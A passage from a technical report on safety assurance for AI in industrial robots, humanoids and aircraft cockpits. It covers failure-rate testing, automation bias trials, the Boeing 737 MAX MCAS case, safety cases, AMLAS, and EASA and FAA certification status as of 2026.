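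A conventional program moves the arm along a fixed path, so the integrator can follow that path and look for places where the arm comes close to a table or a post. A vision-language-action model has no fixed path, so the worst point could be anywhere in the permitted workspace. Using software limits to shrink that workspace reduces the number of places to measure.

Integrators also trigger every safety input by opening the gate, breaking the light beams, pressing each emergency stop and disconnecting the sensor. They check that the robot stops and does not restart until somebody resets it. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends withdrawing the robot's authorisation to move at random points in a task and comparing its behaviour with an approved plan. Stopping partway through an action can itself be dangerous, for example if the robot is lowering a heavy part onto a narrow support.

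These tests show that the robot stops when it receives a signal, but not that the sensor will detect every person. Showing that is much harder if the sensor relies on a neural network.

### When AI has to detect the person

A light curtain stops the robot whether a worker or a trolley breaks the beams. A camera with a neural network could tell them apart and keep the robot working when there is no danger. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* covers workplaces where people, driverless vehicles and other robots all enter the robot's area. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that calculate everywhere a person and a robot could move next. These methods let the robot keep working with someone only about 0.2 metres away, provided the system continuously measures the person's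 position.

It is difficult to show by testing alone that a network detects people reliably enough to meet PL d. Suppose people enter a robot's area ten times an hour, and each person the network misses counts as a dangerous failure. The upper limit of PL d is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which allows one miss in 10 million entries. Testing would require about 30 million independent entries without a miss, including entries by people who are crouching, carrying boxes or partly hidden behind a machine.

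Michael Bearman argues in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* that AI should never perform safety functions. He writes that a learned system has no true fail-safe because nobody fully understands how it will behave in every situation. He wants the system that stops the robot to follow defined, verifiable rules and work even when the AI is wrong about its surroundings. Bearman is chief administrative and safety officer at Vecna Robotics, according to MarketScale's *Robot Safety Is a Survival Skill, Not a Perk*, so he knows such systems well but also has a commercial interest. He relies mainly on chatbots' fabricated answers as evidence that AI is unpredictable. He gives no figures for how often networks fail to detect people, and a chatbot's error rate is a poor guide to that.

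Suppliers of context-aware protection take the opposite view. Mint reports that Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and lets it continue when they are not. Fort Robotics sells controllers and software that combine several sources of information, such as a person's location and pose. Its chief executive, Samuel Reeves, says this information must be reliable enough for the robot to use in safety decisions. So far these are product descriptions, without published figures on how often the systems fail to detect people or stop the robot unnecessarily.

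Nvidia's Amit Goel also says that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. Frequent communication could help the safety system predict where the robot is going, but it could also let one fault affect both systems, just as dirt on a shared lens can affect both an AI and its monitor.

Processing time is another obstacle. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that the separation distance must allow for hardware faults and for the software's longest possible processing time, not its average. The framework leaves the robot's stopping distance out of the formula because it is designed to slow the robot and avoid stops. That may improve productivity, but the robot would still need a conventional protective stop in case the slowing fails.

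The dispute depends largely on what the AI is allowed to do. If it can only add stops, the conventional protection is unchanged when the AI misses a person. Ding and colleagues run an obstacle detector on their robot as an extra precaution of this kind, and they exclude it from the safety argument because nobody has established its performance level. This arrangement saves no production time, because the light curtain still stops the robot for every trolley. To save time, the AI must prevent or delay a stop, and then a person it misses can get hurt. An integrator can reduce that risk by also keeping the robot within the contact limits, so that a collision would not cause an injury.

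Mint mentions no certificate for the Nvidia or Fort Robotics systems. The certified products in the installation that Ding and colleagues built are a conventional SICK light curtain and Siemens safety controller. Established methods can assess this equipment up to the point where the controller sends the stop command, but not how the robot responds. Buyers should likewise check what a certificate for an AI safety product covers. A certificate for the processor alone may show that the calculations run reliably, but not that the network recognises a kneeling worker.

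### Why humanoids need a different answer

All the protection described so far relies on a robot being harmless without power. A two-legged robot must keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so it falls if a contactor cuts the power. Bearman points out that a flat battery also makes the robot fall, wherever it is standing. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kilograms).

Machinery engineers distinguish three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 leaves the power on. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare a humanoid's stop to category 1, but their robot needs power to stay standing after it stops, which is closer to category 2.

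In one test, a Unitree G1 humanoid carried small cubes between two workstations. Conveyors surrounded most of its 3-by-1.5-metre area, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When someone broke the beams, the safety controller sent a wireless command, and the robot's own balancing program had to bring it to a standstill. The AI or control program that moves the robot has therefore become part of the safety function. The balancing program replaces the contactors in the Siemens example, but nobody has established its dangerous failure rate.

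| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Safety controller receives and processes the signal | 19 to 50 ms |
| Wireless message arrives | 30 to 39 ms, with a cut-off at 192 ms |
| Robot's computer receives the command | 5 to 20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300 to 1,000 ms |

With the usual wireless delay, the paper gives a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, in which a person walks 1.76 metres. If a message takes the full 192 milliseconds allowed before the system treats the connection as lost, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds and the person walks just over 2 metres. Both distances are longer than the shorter side of the robot's area, even before adding the intrusion allowance and the robot's movement towards the person.

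A walking robot with one foot in the air usually has to finish the step before it can stop, and a very abrupt stop may make it fall. Engineers therefore have to use the longest stopping time when they calculate the safe distance between the robot and people. They should also allow for a fall, since a robot 1.7 metres tall could hit someone about that far from its feet.

Ding and colleagues interrupted communication in four ways, with three trials each. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging but still compatible with a fall in up to 22% of such stops. The team left full measurements of stopping distance and reliability to a later study. They also mention a neural network, developed by Sun and colleagues, that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before it is too late. The network's prediction is a probability,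 which is not the failure rate that the machinery standards require.

For now, physical separation is the easiest protection to justify, provided the barrier can withstand a falling robot. Some manufacturers try to prevent the fall or make it less dangerous. Mint describes a 176-pound humanoid from the German company Neura Robotics that tries to regain its balance after a fault, such as a knee joint that stops responding. If it can't, it is designed to collapse onto itself instead of toppling over. The company's founder says this reduces the risk to people nearby, but Mint reports no test results. Dexmate avoids legs and puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. If such a robot stays upright without power, an ordinary protective stop can work.

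No published standard yet covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. According to ISO's proposal for one, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, and ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover the robots themselves, and a separate Part 2 will cover installing them in a workplace.

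ISO 25785-1 was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/WD 25785-1*, and ISO had started consulting on a committee draft by mid-2026. It still has to go through wider comment, voting and final approval. Publication is expected by mid-2028, which fits the three-year timeline, starting in July 2025, that Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes.

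### An accident with bear repellent

A robot can harm people without colliding with them, so protection against collisions does not prevent every injury. In 2018 a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent during normal operation. EHS Today reports that more than 50 workers received treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. Bearman's brief account does not explain how the robot pierced the can, but it gives enough detail to compare the layers of protection.

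| Layer | Would it have prevented the injuries? |
|---|---|
| Separation distance | Probably not, because the chemical could spread much further than the robot's stopping distance |
| Limits on contact with people | No, because the chemical caused the injuries, not a blow from the robot |
| AI that detects people | Probably not, for the same reason as the separation distance |
| Limit on the force applied to goods | Possibly, if the robot crushed the can |
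| Rules on which goods the robot may handle | Yes, if they had excluded pressurised cans or required protective packaging |

Bearman uses the accident to argue for a risk assessment at each site before a robot starts work. An American standard for mobile robots now requires the organisations that deploy them to carry one out. The accident is weaker evidence for his view that AI must stay out of the safety function. By his own account, the robot did what it was designed to do, so a separate stop function would not have stopped it. An AI that recognised hazardous goods might have helped as an extra check. The site assessment would have prevented the accident only if somebody had considered what would happen when a robot damaged an aerosol can.

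## Testing pilots and operators together with the AI

Many designs rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. A pilot can ignore bad advice, and a factory worker can press a stop button. This works only if the person notices the error, understands it and acts in time. Engineers have to test people with the system to find out whether they do.

One reason people fail to catch errors is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. A crew might follow wrong advice to divert to an airport whose runway is too short, or overlook another aircraft because the traffic detector missed it and no alert sounded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies that found both kinds of error with ordinary automation, in settings such as aviation, and says the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how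 accountable people are for the result.

### What Boeing's simulator tests left out

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when designers assume how pilots will respond without properly testing that assumption. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was fixed logic, not AI. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

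NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how Boeing had assessed this hazard. Boeing classified unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", which allows a rate of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The classification depended on several assumptions, which were consistent with FAA rules and guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognise that the stabiliser was moving when it should not.
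- They could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately adjust the stabiliser to relieve the force on the control column.
- If the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off its electric motor.

In Boeing's simulator tests, engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column become heavier. But the engineers did not simulate the false sensor reading that triggered MCAS on the real flights. That reading also made the captain's control column vibrate, which is a stall warning, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots on those flights had to identify the stabiliser problem among all these signals.

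Three crews faced this situation. On the Lion Air flight before the first crash, the captain switched the motor off, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again, and the flight landed safely. The next crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, the last few only partly. The Ethiopian crew identified the right procedure, but that was not enough to save the aircraft. They discussed the cut-off switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim and the crew had to keep pulling on the column. Judging by the flight data, the motor had power again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

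A wrong assumption about pilots can make the permitted failure rate far too high. If engineers had classified the same event as catastrophic, the limit would have been 10⁻⁹ per hour, 10,000 times stricter.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Manufacturers of large aircraft should consider how all the alerts that may accompany a failure affect how pilots recognize and respond to it, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The FAA should develop better methods to test assumptions about pilots and use those methods in certification. It should also set standards for tools that show the crew which action to take first when several alerts occur together, and then require such tools. The remaining recommendation was to inform foreign regulators. The board relied on preliminary accident reports because the investigations were still under way.

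Testers can easily make the same omission with an AI. Suppose a failing GPS receiver causes a collision adviser to give wrong advice. If testers put only the wrong advice on the display, they leave out the navigation and terrain warnings that the bad receiver would also cause. They should inject the fault into the receiver and let it affect every system that uses the signal.

### How to run a simulator trial

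Suppose an airline wants an assistant that recommends where to divert in an emergency. A sound trial would have these steps:

1. Choose the errors to test from the hazard analysis, such as recommending an airport whose runway is too short. For each error, write down the correct response and the latest moment at which it would still work.
2. Recruit ordinary airline crews with a normal range of experience, not test pilots or people who helped design the assistant.
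3. Train them as the airline would. Tell them that the assistant can make mistakes, but not when or how often.
4. Assign crews at random to fly with no assistant, with correct advice or with wrong advice.
5. Create a realistic workload, with radio calls, checklists and every alert that the same fault would cause. Crews in the wrong-advice group should first receive a long run of good advice.
6. Record whether the crew noticed the error, how long they took to notice it and to act, and how the flight ended.
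7. Ask the crew what they thought was happening, because they may have rejected wrong advice for an unrelated reason.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) used a similar design to study decisions in medical emergencies. Each participant judged 12 cases: three without AI support, three with an AI summary of the information, and six with both a summary and a recommendation. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes, and set its accuracy at 75%. An error rate this high provides plenty of data, but it may also make people more suspicious than they would be of a system that is wrong once in 1,000 flights. A cockpit trial with frequent errors could therefore overstate the share of errors that crews would catch in service.

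Testers should score responses to right and wrong advice separately. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy, used this scheme:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct use | Automation bias |
| The person rejects it | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. These figures can't be applied to pilots, and the experiment did not test whether people overlook a problem when the AI gives no warning.

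A condition without AI is needed to show whether the assistant helps. Suppose 85% of crews choose a suitable airport on their own, 97% do so with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the overall share is:

0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 95%

Without the assistant, 85% of crews choose a suitable airport. The assistant raises that share by about 10 percentage points on average, but when it is wrong, the share falls to 50%. If it were right less than about 74% of the time, crews would do better without it.

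### What 20 successful crews can show

Suppose 20 crews each receive one piece of wrong advice and all of them catch the error. If p is the chance that a crew misses it, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting it to 0.05, as in the earlier formula for tests without failures, gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

A miss rate of up to about 14% is therefore still possible at 95% confidence. Larger trials give a lower limit:

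| Crews, all of whom catch the error | Highest miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of the 20 crews misses the error, the limit rises to about 22%.

Suppose the assistant gives dangerously wrong advice once in 10,000 flight hours. If designers assume that crews miss one such error in 1,000, the combined rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. However, the trial with 20 crews can support a rate no lower than 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is above the limit for major failures. Showing that crews miss only one error in 1,000 would take about 3,000 crews, more than any airline could provide, so a design with a stricter limit usually needs an automatic fallback as well.

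Giving each of the 20 crews ten wrong recommendations would not produce 200 independent results, because a crew would be on guard after the first one. Each crew's response to its first wrong recommendation is therefore the best guide to what would happen in service. The limit also applies only to the errors and workload in the trial, because crews who all notice an absurd recommendation may still miss a plausible one.

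### Pilots with a language-model assistant

*A Pilot Study*, presented by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues at a workshop in March 2025, reports an experiment with 23 volunteer pilots. Each flew two simulated departures from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, in conditions modelled on real accidents. One group could ask questions of Claude 3 Opus, a language model that could search aircraft manuals, flying videos and airport information. The other group had LISA, the team's own program, which compares the aircraft's state with past accidents and gives short warnings without being asked.

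In the first scenario, the engine had lost some power, and the only correct response was not to take off. The rev counter showed about 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. In the second, the engine worked, but the wind favoured a take-off towards rising ground. The pilots also had to find the right flap setting in a 419-page handbook and keep up their speed in thin, hot air. They had two attempts.

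| Share of pilots who | With the language model | With LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the take-off with a weak engine | 0% | 80% |
| Climbed clear of the mountains | 36% | 100% |

Arnold and colleagues attribute two crashes directly to the language model's answers, and call this the first such result. A pilot who doesn't suspect an engine problem has no reason to ask about it, which may explain why a question-and-answer assistant had so little effect in the first scenario.

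The differences are large even for such small groups, but the comparison has several weaknesses. No group flew without an assistant, so the trial can't show whether pilots did worse with the language model than they would have alone. The team built LISA from accident reports and then tested it on recreated accidents, which favours it. Both scenarios were dangerous, so the trial doesn't measure how often LISA would disturb pilots on safe flights. A program that always warned against taking off would have passed the first scenario. Most of the volunteers were not airline pilots, and they flew an unfamiliar aircraft on home simulator equipment. Claude 3 Opus dates from early 2024. Newer models may give fewer false answers, but pilots might then check their answers less.

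*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tested a language-model system that adapts its guidance to the pilot. Eight pilots flew with it in virtual reality, and also flew with only a checklist and error correction, and with guidance presented at random. The random condition helps separate the benefit of well-chosen guidance from the benefit of any prompt. Eight pilots are too few to show that errors are rare, since even if all eight succeeded, an error rate of up to 31% would still be possible.

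DLR (2025) describes a larger simulator study in which 21 commercial pilots used a digital assistant called AIR-DA. Collins Aerospace developed the assistant with Boeing, according to *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. The study examined how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it, and how the AI affects their workload and awareness of the situation. These measures are useful, but a crew with a light workload can still follow wrong advice.

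Stanford University (2026) reports that researchers tested an iPad assistant that searches manuals, first in a simulator and then in flight aboard a Learjet 25. When the assistant spots a warning light, the crew can get guidance within seconds instead of looking through checklists. The researchers were still analysing the results when the university published its account in January 2026.

### Explanations and over-reliance

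An explanation can help a pilot notice that the AI has used an old weather report. But an explanation can also make wrong advice sound well founded, and it takes time to read. The evidence from pilots does not yet show which effect is stronger.

Much of this research used the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS), which helps crews choose an alternative route or airport. DLR developed it in LOKI, a four-year project on cooperation between people and AI in aviation that combined studies in realistic simulators with laboratory experiments (DLR, *LOKI*). Ternus (2024) tested IPAS with 18 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator to see how usable it was and whether more detailed explanations changed their trust in it. The pilots were willing to use the system and found the interface easy to use.

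*Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) later compared two versions of the IPAS interface with different amounts of explanation. More transparency did not necessarily increase trust, but it did help pilots judge whether their level of trust was appropriate. This gives some reason to hope that explanations reduce over-reliance, but the work is a poster without peer review. Trust is also not the same as behaviour, since a pilot with sensible doubts about the system may still follow its advice when there are only seconds to decide.

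A direct test would give pilots the same wrong advice with and without an explanation and count how many follow it. It would need more pilots than most of these studies had. If 8 of 20 pilots followed the advice without an explanation and 4 of 20 with one, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Another approach is to rely less on finished recommendations. Zhang (2025) argues in a doctoral thesis that people often can't work effectively with recommendations they had no part in producing, particularly wrong ones. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, 2024) tested an alternative called continuous support, which helps the pilot throughout the decision instead of only supplying an answer at the end. The study compared it with recommendations by having 32 professional pilots handle diversions in a realistic setting.

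DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026), which reports LOKI's final findings, concludes that besides explanations, trust depends on clear information about the system's limits, suitable training and introducing new functions gradually. In the project's other main experiment, human controllers working with a digital air traffic controller handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for their sector. That result doesn't show whether the controllers would have caught the digital controller's mistakes.

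### EASA's requirements for human-AI teaming

EASA, which took part in LOKI, covers five human-factors topics in its 2024 guidance: explanations during operation, human-AI teaming, style of interaction, error management and failure management. A developer therefore has to consider both how a pilot recovers from a mistake in using the AI and what happens when the AI fails.

The requirements for teaming depend on how people and the AI divide the work. At Level 2A, which EASA calls cooperation, the AI helps the pilot reach the pilot's own goal, and the division of tasks is fixed in advance. At Level 2B, called collaboration, the pilot and the AI work towards a shared goal and can change the plan or reassign tasks during the flight. This requires good communication and a shared understanding of the situation.

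Tests of the two levels should therefore differ. If a Level 2A assistant sets the radio frequency, testers can enter a wrong one and see whether the pilot notices. At Level 2B, they should also reassign tasks between the crew and the assistant during the flight. For example, an assistant that has been monitoring the fuel might return that task to the crew while they are talking to a controller. If the crew miss the message, nobody is monitoring the fuel, even though neither the pilots nor the assistant made an error in monitoring it.

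The guidance sets non-binding objectives. EASA's regulatory proposal of November 2025 also covers human factors for AI that assists people and AI that works with them. Ryan reports that, as of September 2026, the agency had not responded to the public comments on the proposal.

### Robot operators and non-routine work

Gates and light curtains protect factory workers during normal production, but many robot accidents happen when someone is setting up the robot, testing a change, clearing a fault or doing maintenance. The worker is then often within reach of the arm, and some of the usual protection may be switched off.

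For most repairs, the worker can disconnect the power and lock the switch so that nobody else can turn it back on. Programming and testing are harder to protect because the arm has to move. The robot then normally runs at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the worker holds an enabling switch in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the arm, since a startled person may do either. But the worker still has to react, and the arm keeps moving until it stops:

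distance = speed × (worker's reaction time + robot's stopping time)

If the worker takes 1 second to react and the robot takes 0.2 seconds to stop, an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second travels up to 30 centimetres before stopping. If the worker takes 2 seconds to react because the movement looked normal at first, the arm travels up to 55 centimetres. At 1 metre per second, the distances are up to 1.2 and 2.2 metres.

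A learned model may lengthen a worker's reaction time, because when the arm has no fixed path, a wrong movement can look like ordinary variation. In the frozen-camera tests by Suh and colleagues, the commands stayed almost normal for the first 20 steps, so a worker would have had nothing to notice. Such an arm may also stand still while someone frees a jammed bracket, then move as soon as the camera shows a clear path.

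An experiment on this can follow the same plan as the cockpit trial. Operators and maintenance staff clear a jam or test a new task, with the arm at low speed and a soft dummy tool in its gripper. At an unannounced moment, the arm makes a harmless but unexpected movement, such as starting early or reaching for the wrong tray. The testers record whether the worker noticed, how quickly they released the switch and where their hands were. A second group does the same work with a conventionally programmed robot, which shows how much the learned model adds to the reaction time. Testers can try faster and more dangerous movements in virtual reality, but people may react differently when they know the arm can't hurt them.

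Testers should repeat the experiment after several weeks of trouble-free work, when operators may have stopped watching the arm closely. They should also record how people enter the robot's area. If clearing a jam takes ten seconds and locking off the power takes three minutes, some workers will skip the lock. The designer can then make the safe method quicker, for example with a tool that frees the bracket from outside the gate.

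## The safety case and the approval of the system

Tests with pilots and operators provide the last kind of evidence. The developer then has to show that all the evidence together supports the use it wants approved. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### A safety case for a runway detector

Suppose a camera-based detector shows the pilot where the runway is. The pilot can also see the runway, so the team classifies a misleading display as a major failure, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The main claim is:

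"On daytime approaches with at least 5 kilometres of visibility, the detector misleads the pilot less than once in 100,000 flight hours."

The pilot is misled only if the detector puts the runway more than 15 metres from its true position, the monitor that compares it with GPS gives no warning, and the pilot doesn't notice. The team allots a limit to each:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 10⁻⁵ per approach

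If each flight lasts two hours and has one approach, this is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, half the permitted rate. The claim then splits into five smaller ones:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots use the detector only in the stated conditions | Operating rules, training, a visibility monitor | Crews follow the rules | Crews leave it on at dusk because it usually works |
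| It is more than 15 metres wrong on at most 1 in 100 approaches | 300 independent approaches at new airports, with no such error | The approaches represent normal service | All took place in summer, with the sun high |
| The monitor misses at most 1 in 100 of these errors | 300 injected errors, all detected | GPS and the detector go wrong for different reasons | Both use the same wrong runway coordinates |
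| Pilots miss at most 1 in 10 of the remaining errors | 29 crews, each with one unannounced error, all notice it | Crews behave as they would in service | After a thousand good approaches, crews stop checking |
| The installed software matches the tested model | The test set, run again on the aircraft's computer | Nobody changes it afterwards | A later update alters the answers |

Dividing the claim is attractive mainly because all of these tests are practical to run. But each of the three numerical tests has up to a 5% chance of passing a part that is worse than its limit, so the chance that at least one of them does so may be as high as 15%.

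The multiplication also assumes independence. If 5% of the detector's errors come from wrong coordinates that the monitor shares, the rate becomes:

1/100 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/100) × 1/10 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵ per approach

That is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, three times the limit. The 300 injected errors would not reveal the problem if the team added them only to the detector's output. The team can give the monitor coordinates from a separate survey, or restrict the claim to airports whose coordinates someone has checked. If it does neither, it should record the doubt as unresolved.

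### AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. Each of its six stages produces a piece of the argument along with its evidence:

1. Scope: take the safety requirements from the hazard analysis of the whole system and decide which ones the learned component must help to meet.
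2. Requirements: turn these into measurable targets, such as the 15-metre limit, and state the conditions in which they must hold.
3. Data: specify what the data must contain, collect them and justify any gaps.
4. Learning: train the model and record the reasons for the main design choices.
5. Verification: test the model against its requirements with data that the developers did not use to build it.
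6. Deployment: install the model, check it with the real sensors and monitors, and confirm that the system tolerates its remaining errors.

If a stage produces a bad result, the team returns to an earlier one. The activities in AMLAS overlap heavily with EASA's learning assurance, but under AMLAS the team must also write down why each activity supports the claim. For example, a team that tested 300 landing approaches has to explain why 300 is enough and why those approaches resemble normal service.

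AMLAS does not set a pass mark, so two teams could follow it and accept very different error rates. It also takes the hazard analysis as given. If nobody considered that crews might use the detector at dusk, a team can complete all six stages successfully without anyone noticing the omission.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She thinks they should look for ways it could be unsafe instead.

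The best-known example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had not dealt properly with the danger of fuel leaking onto hot pipes. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

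The same bias can affect a runway detector's test results on a small scale. Suppose the team flies 312 approaches and discards 12 because "the camera was misaligned". If the detector made a real error on one of those 12, the team would have needed about 470 approaches to support the same limit, but its table would still show 300 approaches without an error.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias isn't specific to safety cases, since an engineer filling in a compliance checklist also wants to finish it. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, focus them on the aircraft's risks, and have people who knew the aircraft write them. Others add a column of doubts like the one in the table, or pay an independent team to find flaws in the argument.

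These remedies partly address Leveson's objection. Reviewers can easily follow up a written doubt, but the authors can still fill the column with doubts they already know how to answer. An independent team is more likely to find the doubts they can't answer if it sees the raw test records, including those from discarded approaches.

To have an aircraft system approved, the applicant must show that it complies with each rule, using a method the aviation authority has accepted. A safety case alone is not enough, and the accepted methods for learned components are still incomplete.

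### The aviation rules in October 2026

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe two strategies in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. EASA writes general guidance first and then applies it to products. The FAA starts with particular products, works out what evidence each one needs, and expects broader standards to follow.

| Document | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
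| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026, with EASA's responses still to come | General specifications for Level 1 and Level 2 AI |
| EASA's second proposal | Planned for 2026 | How these specifications apply to each area of aviation |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Consultation closed in August 2026 | Guidance extended to Level 3 and more AI techniques |
| FAA's AI safety roadmap | First version, 2024 | Principles, without detailed certification rules |
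| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | A development process for learned components |

NPA 2025-07 is a notice of proposed amendment, which EASA uses to publish draft rules for comment. EASA wrote it in response to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI but leaves aviation to apply them through its own rules. The proposal sets out in general terms what trustworthy AI requires. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the second proposal will connect this framework to the existing regulations for each domain. Proposed Issue 03 is the last concept paper that EASA planned under its current AI roadmap.

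Until the rules are final, EASA can use its concept papers to set special conditions for individual products. It requires a network to meet the full rigour of its assigned level, even if the network is a small part of a larger system.

The FAA's roadmap has seven principles, including starting with functions whose failure matters little and gaining experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. The FAA settles new questions in an "issue paper", which records what evidence the agency will accept for one project.

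SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE are writing ARP6983/ED-324 together so that both authorities can accept the same process, as they do with DO-178C for ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication date, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting reports due by mid-2027.

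The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. Developers cannot use it if the hazard analysis requires level A or B, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for those levels. It also leaves out human factors and information security.

In 2025, EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking, and the date has since slipped by six months. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA objects to the standard's emphasis on how developers build a model rather than how the finished model performs. The FAA wants requirements and evidence for the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its operational design domain (ODD), its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small input changes, and the completeness of its data.

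An applicant who wants approval from both the FAA and EASA will probably have to document the process and supply these measurements. In June 2026 the two agencies agreed to align how they approve advanced technologies and to speed up the use of automated flight deck systems (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

### Approvals so far

As of early October 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA is publicly known to have certified a learned function in a civil cockpit. The leading candidate is Daedalean's traffic detector, PilotEye. Daedalean's partner Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, with EASA reviewing the application in parallel, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*. The developers want level C certification, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025).

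The expected certification date has moved several times. Daedalean once planned for 2023. Warwick gave early 2025 in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*. In October 2025 the pilots' association AOPA reported that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, then said a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

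There is no sign that this happened. EASA described its AI work to Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026 and named no approved product, though a first certificate would have been an obvious thing to mention. The defence company Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January. Its announcement refers to Daedalean's "certified" technologies but identifies no certificate (Destinus, 2026). Destinus says the civil work will continue, but Daedalean's former chief executive now runs military programmes.

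EASA's approval of a second candidate, a runway overrun warning system, is not evidence that the agency has accepted a learned function. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected AI to be applied first in such systems and then in traffic detection. In July 2026, AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) reported that EASA had approved one. The system uses "predictive algorithms", but ordinary equations can predict a stopping distance, and airliners have carried conventional systems of this kind for years.

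The FAA has come closest with a simpler function from Collins Aerospace. It suggests the best cruising altitude, using a small neural network in place of a slower calculation. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the function needs only level D. Collins submitted three kinds of evidence:

- the network's design, intended use and ODD
- the training data and the training process
- test results for accuracy and reliability.

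The FAA then approved an issue paper on how this evidence could satisfy its rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that learned functions can be certified under existing processes. Cofer works for Collins. The issue paper settles how to show compliance but does not approve a finished product. This example also provides little evidence about camera networks, because engineers can check an altitude recommendation against the original calculation but have no such calculation for interpreting an image.

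### Factory robots in Europe

A factory robot normally needs no approval from an authority. The manufacturer assesses the risks, keeps a technical file, declares that the machine meets European law and attaches the CE mark. The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, keeps this system but makes an exception for some uses of AI.

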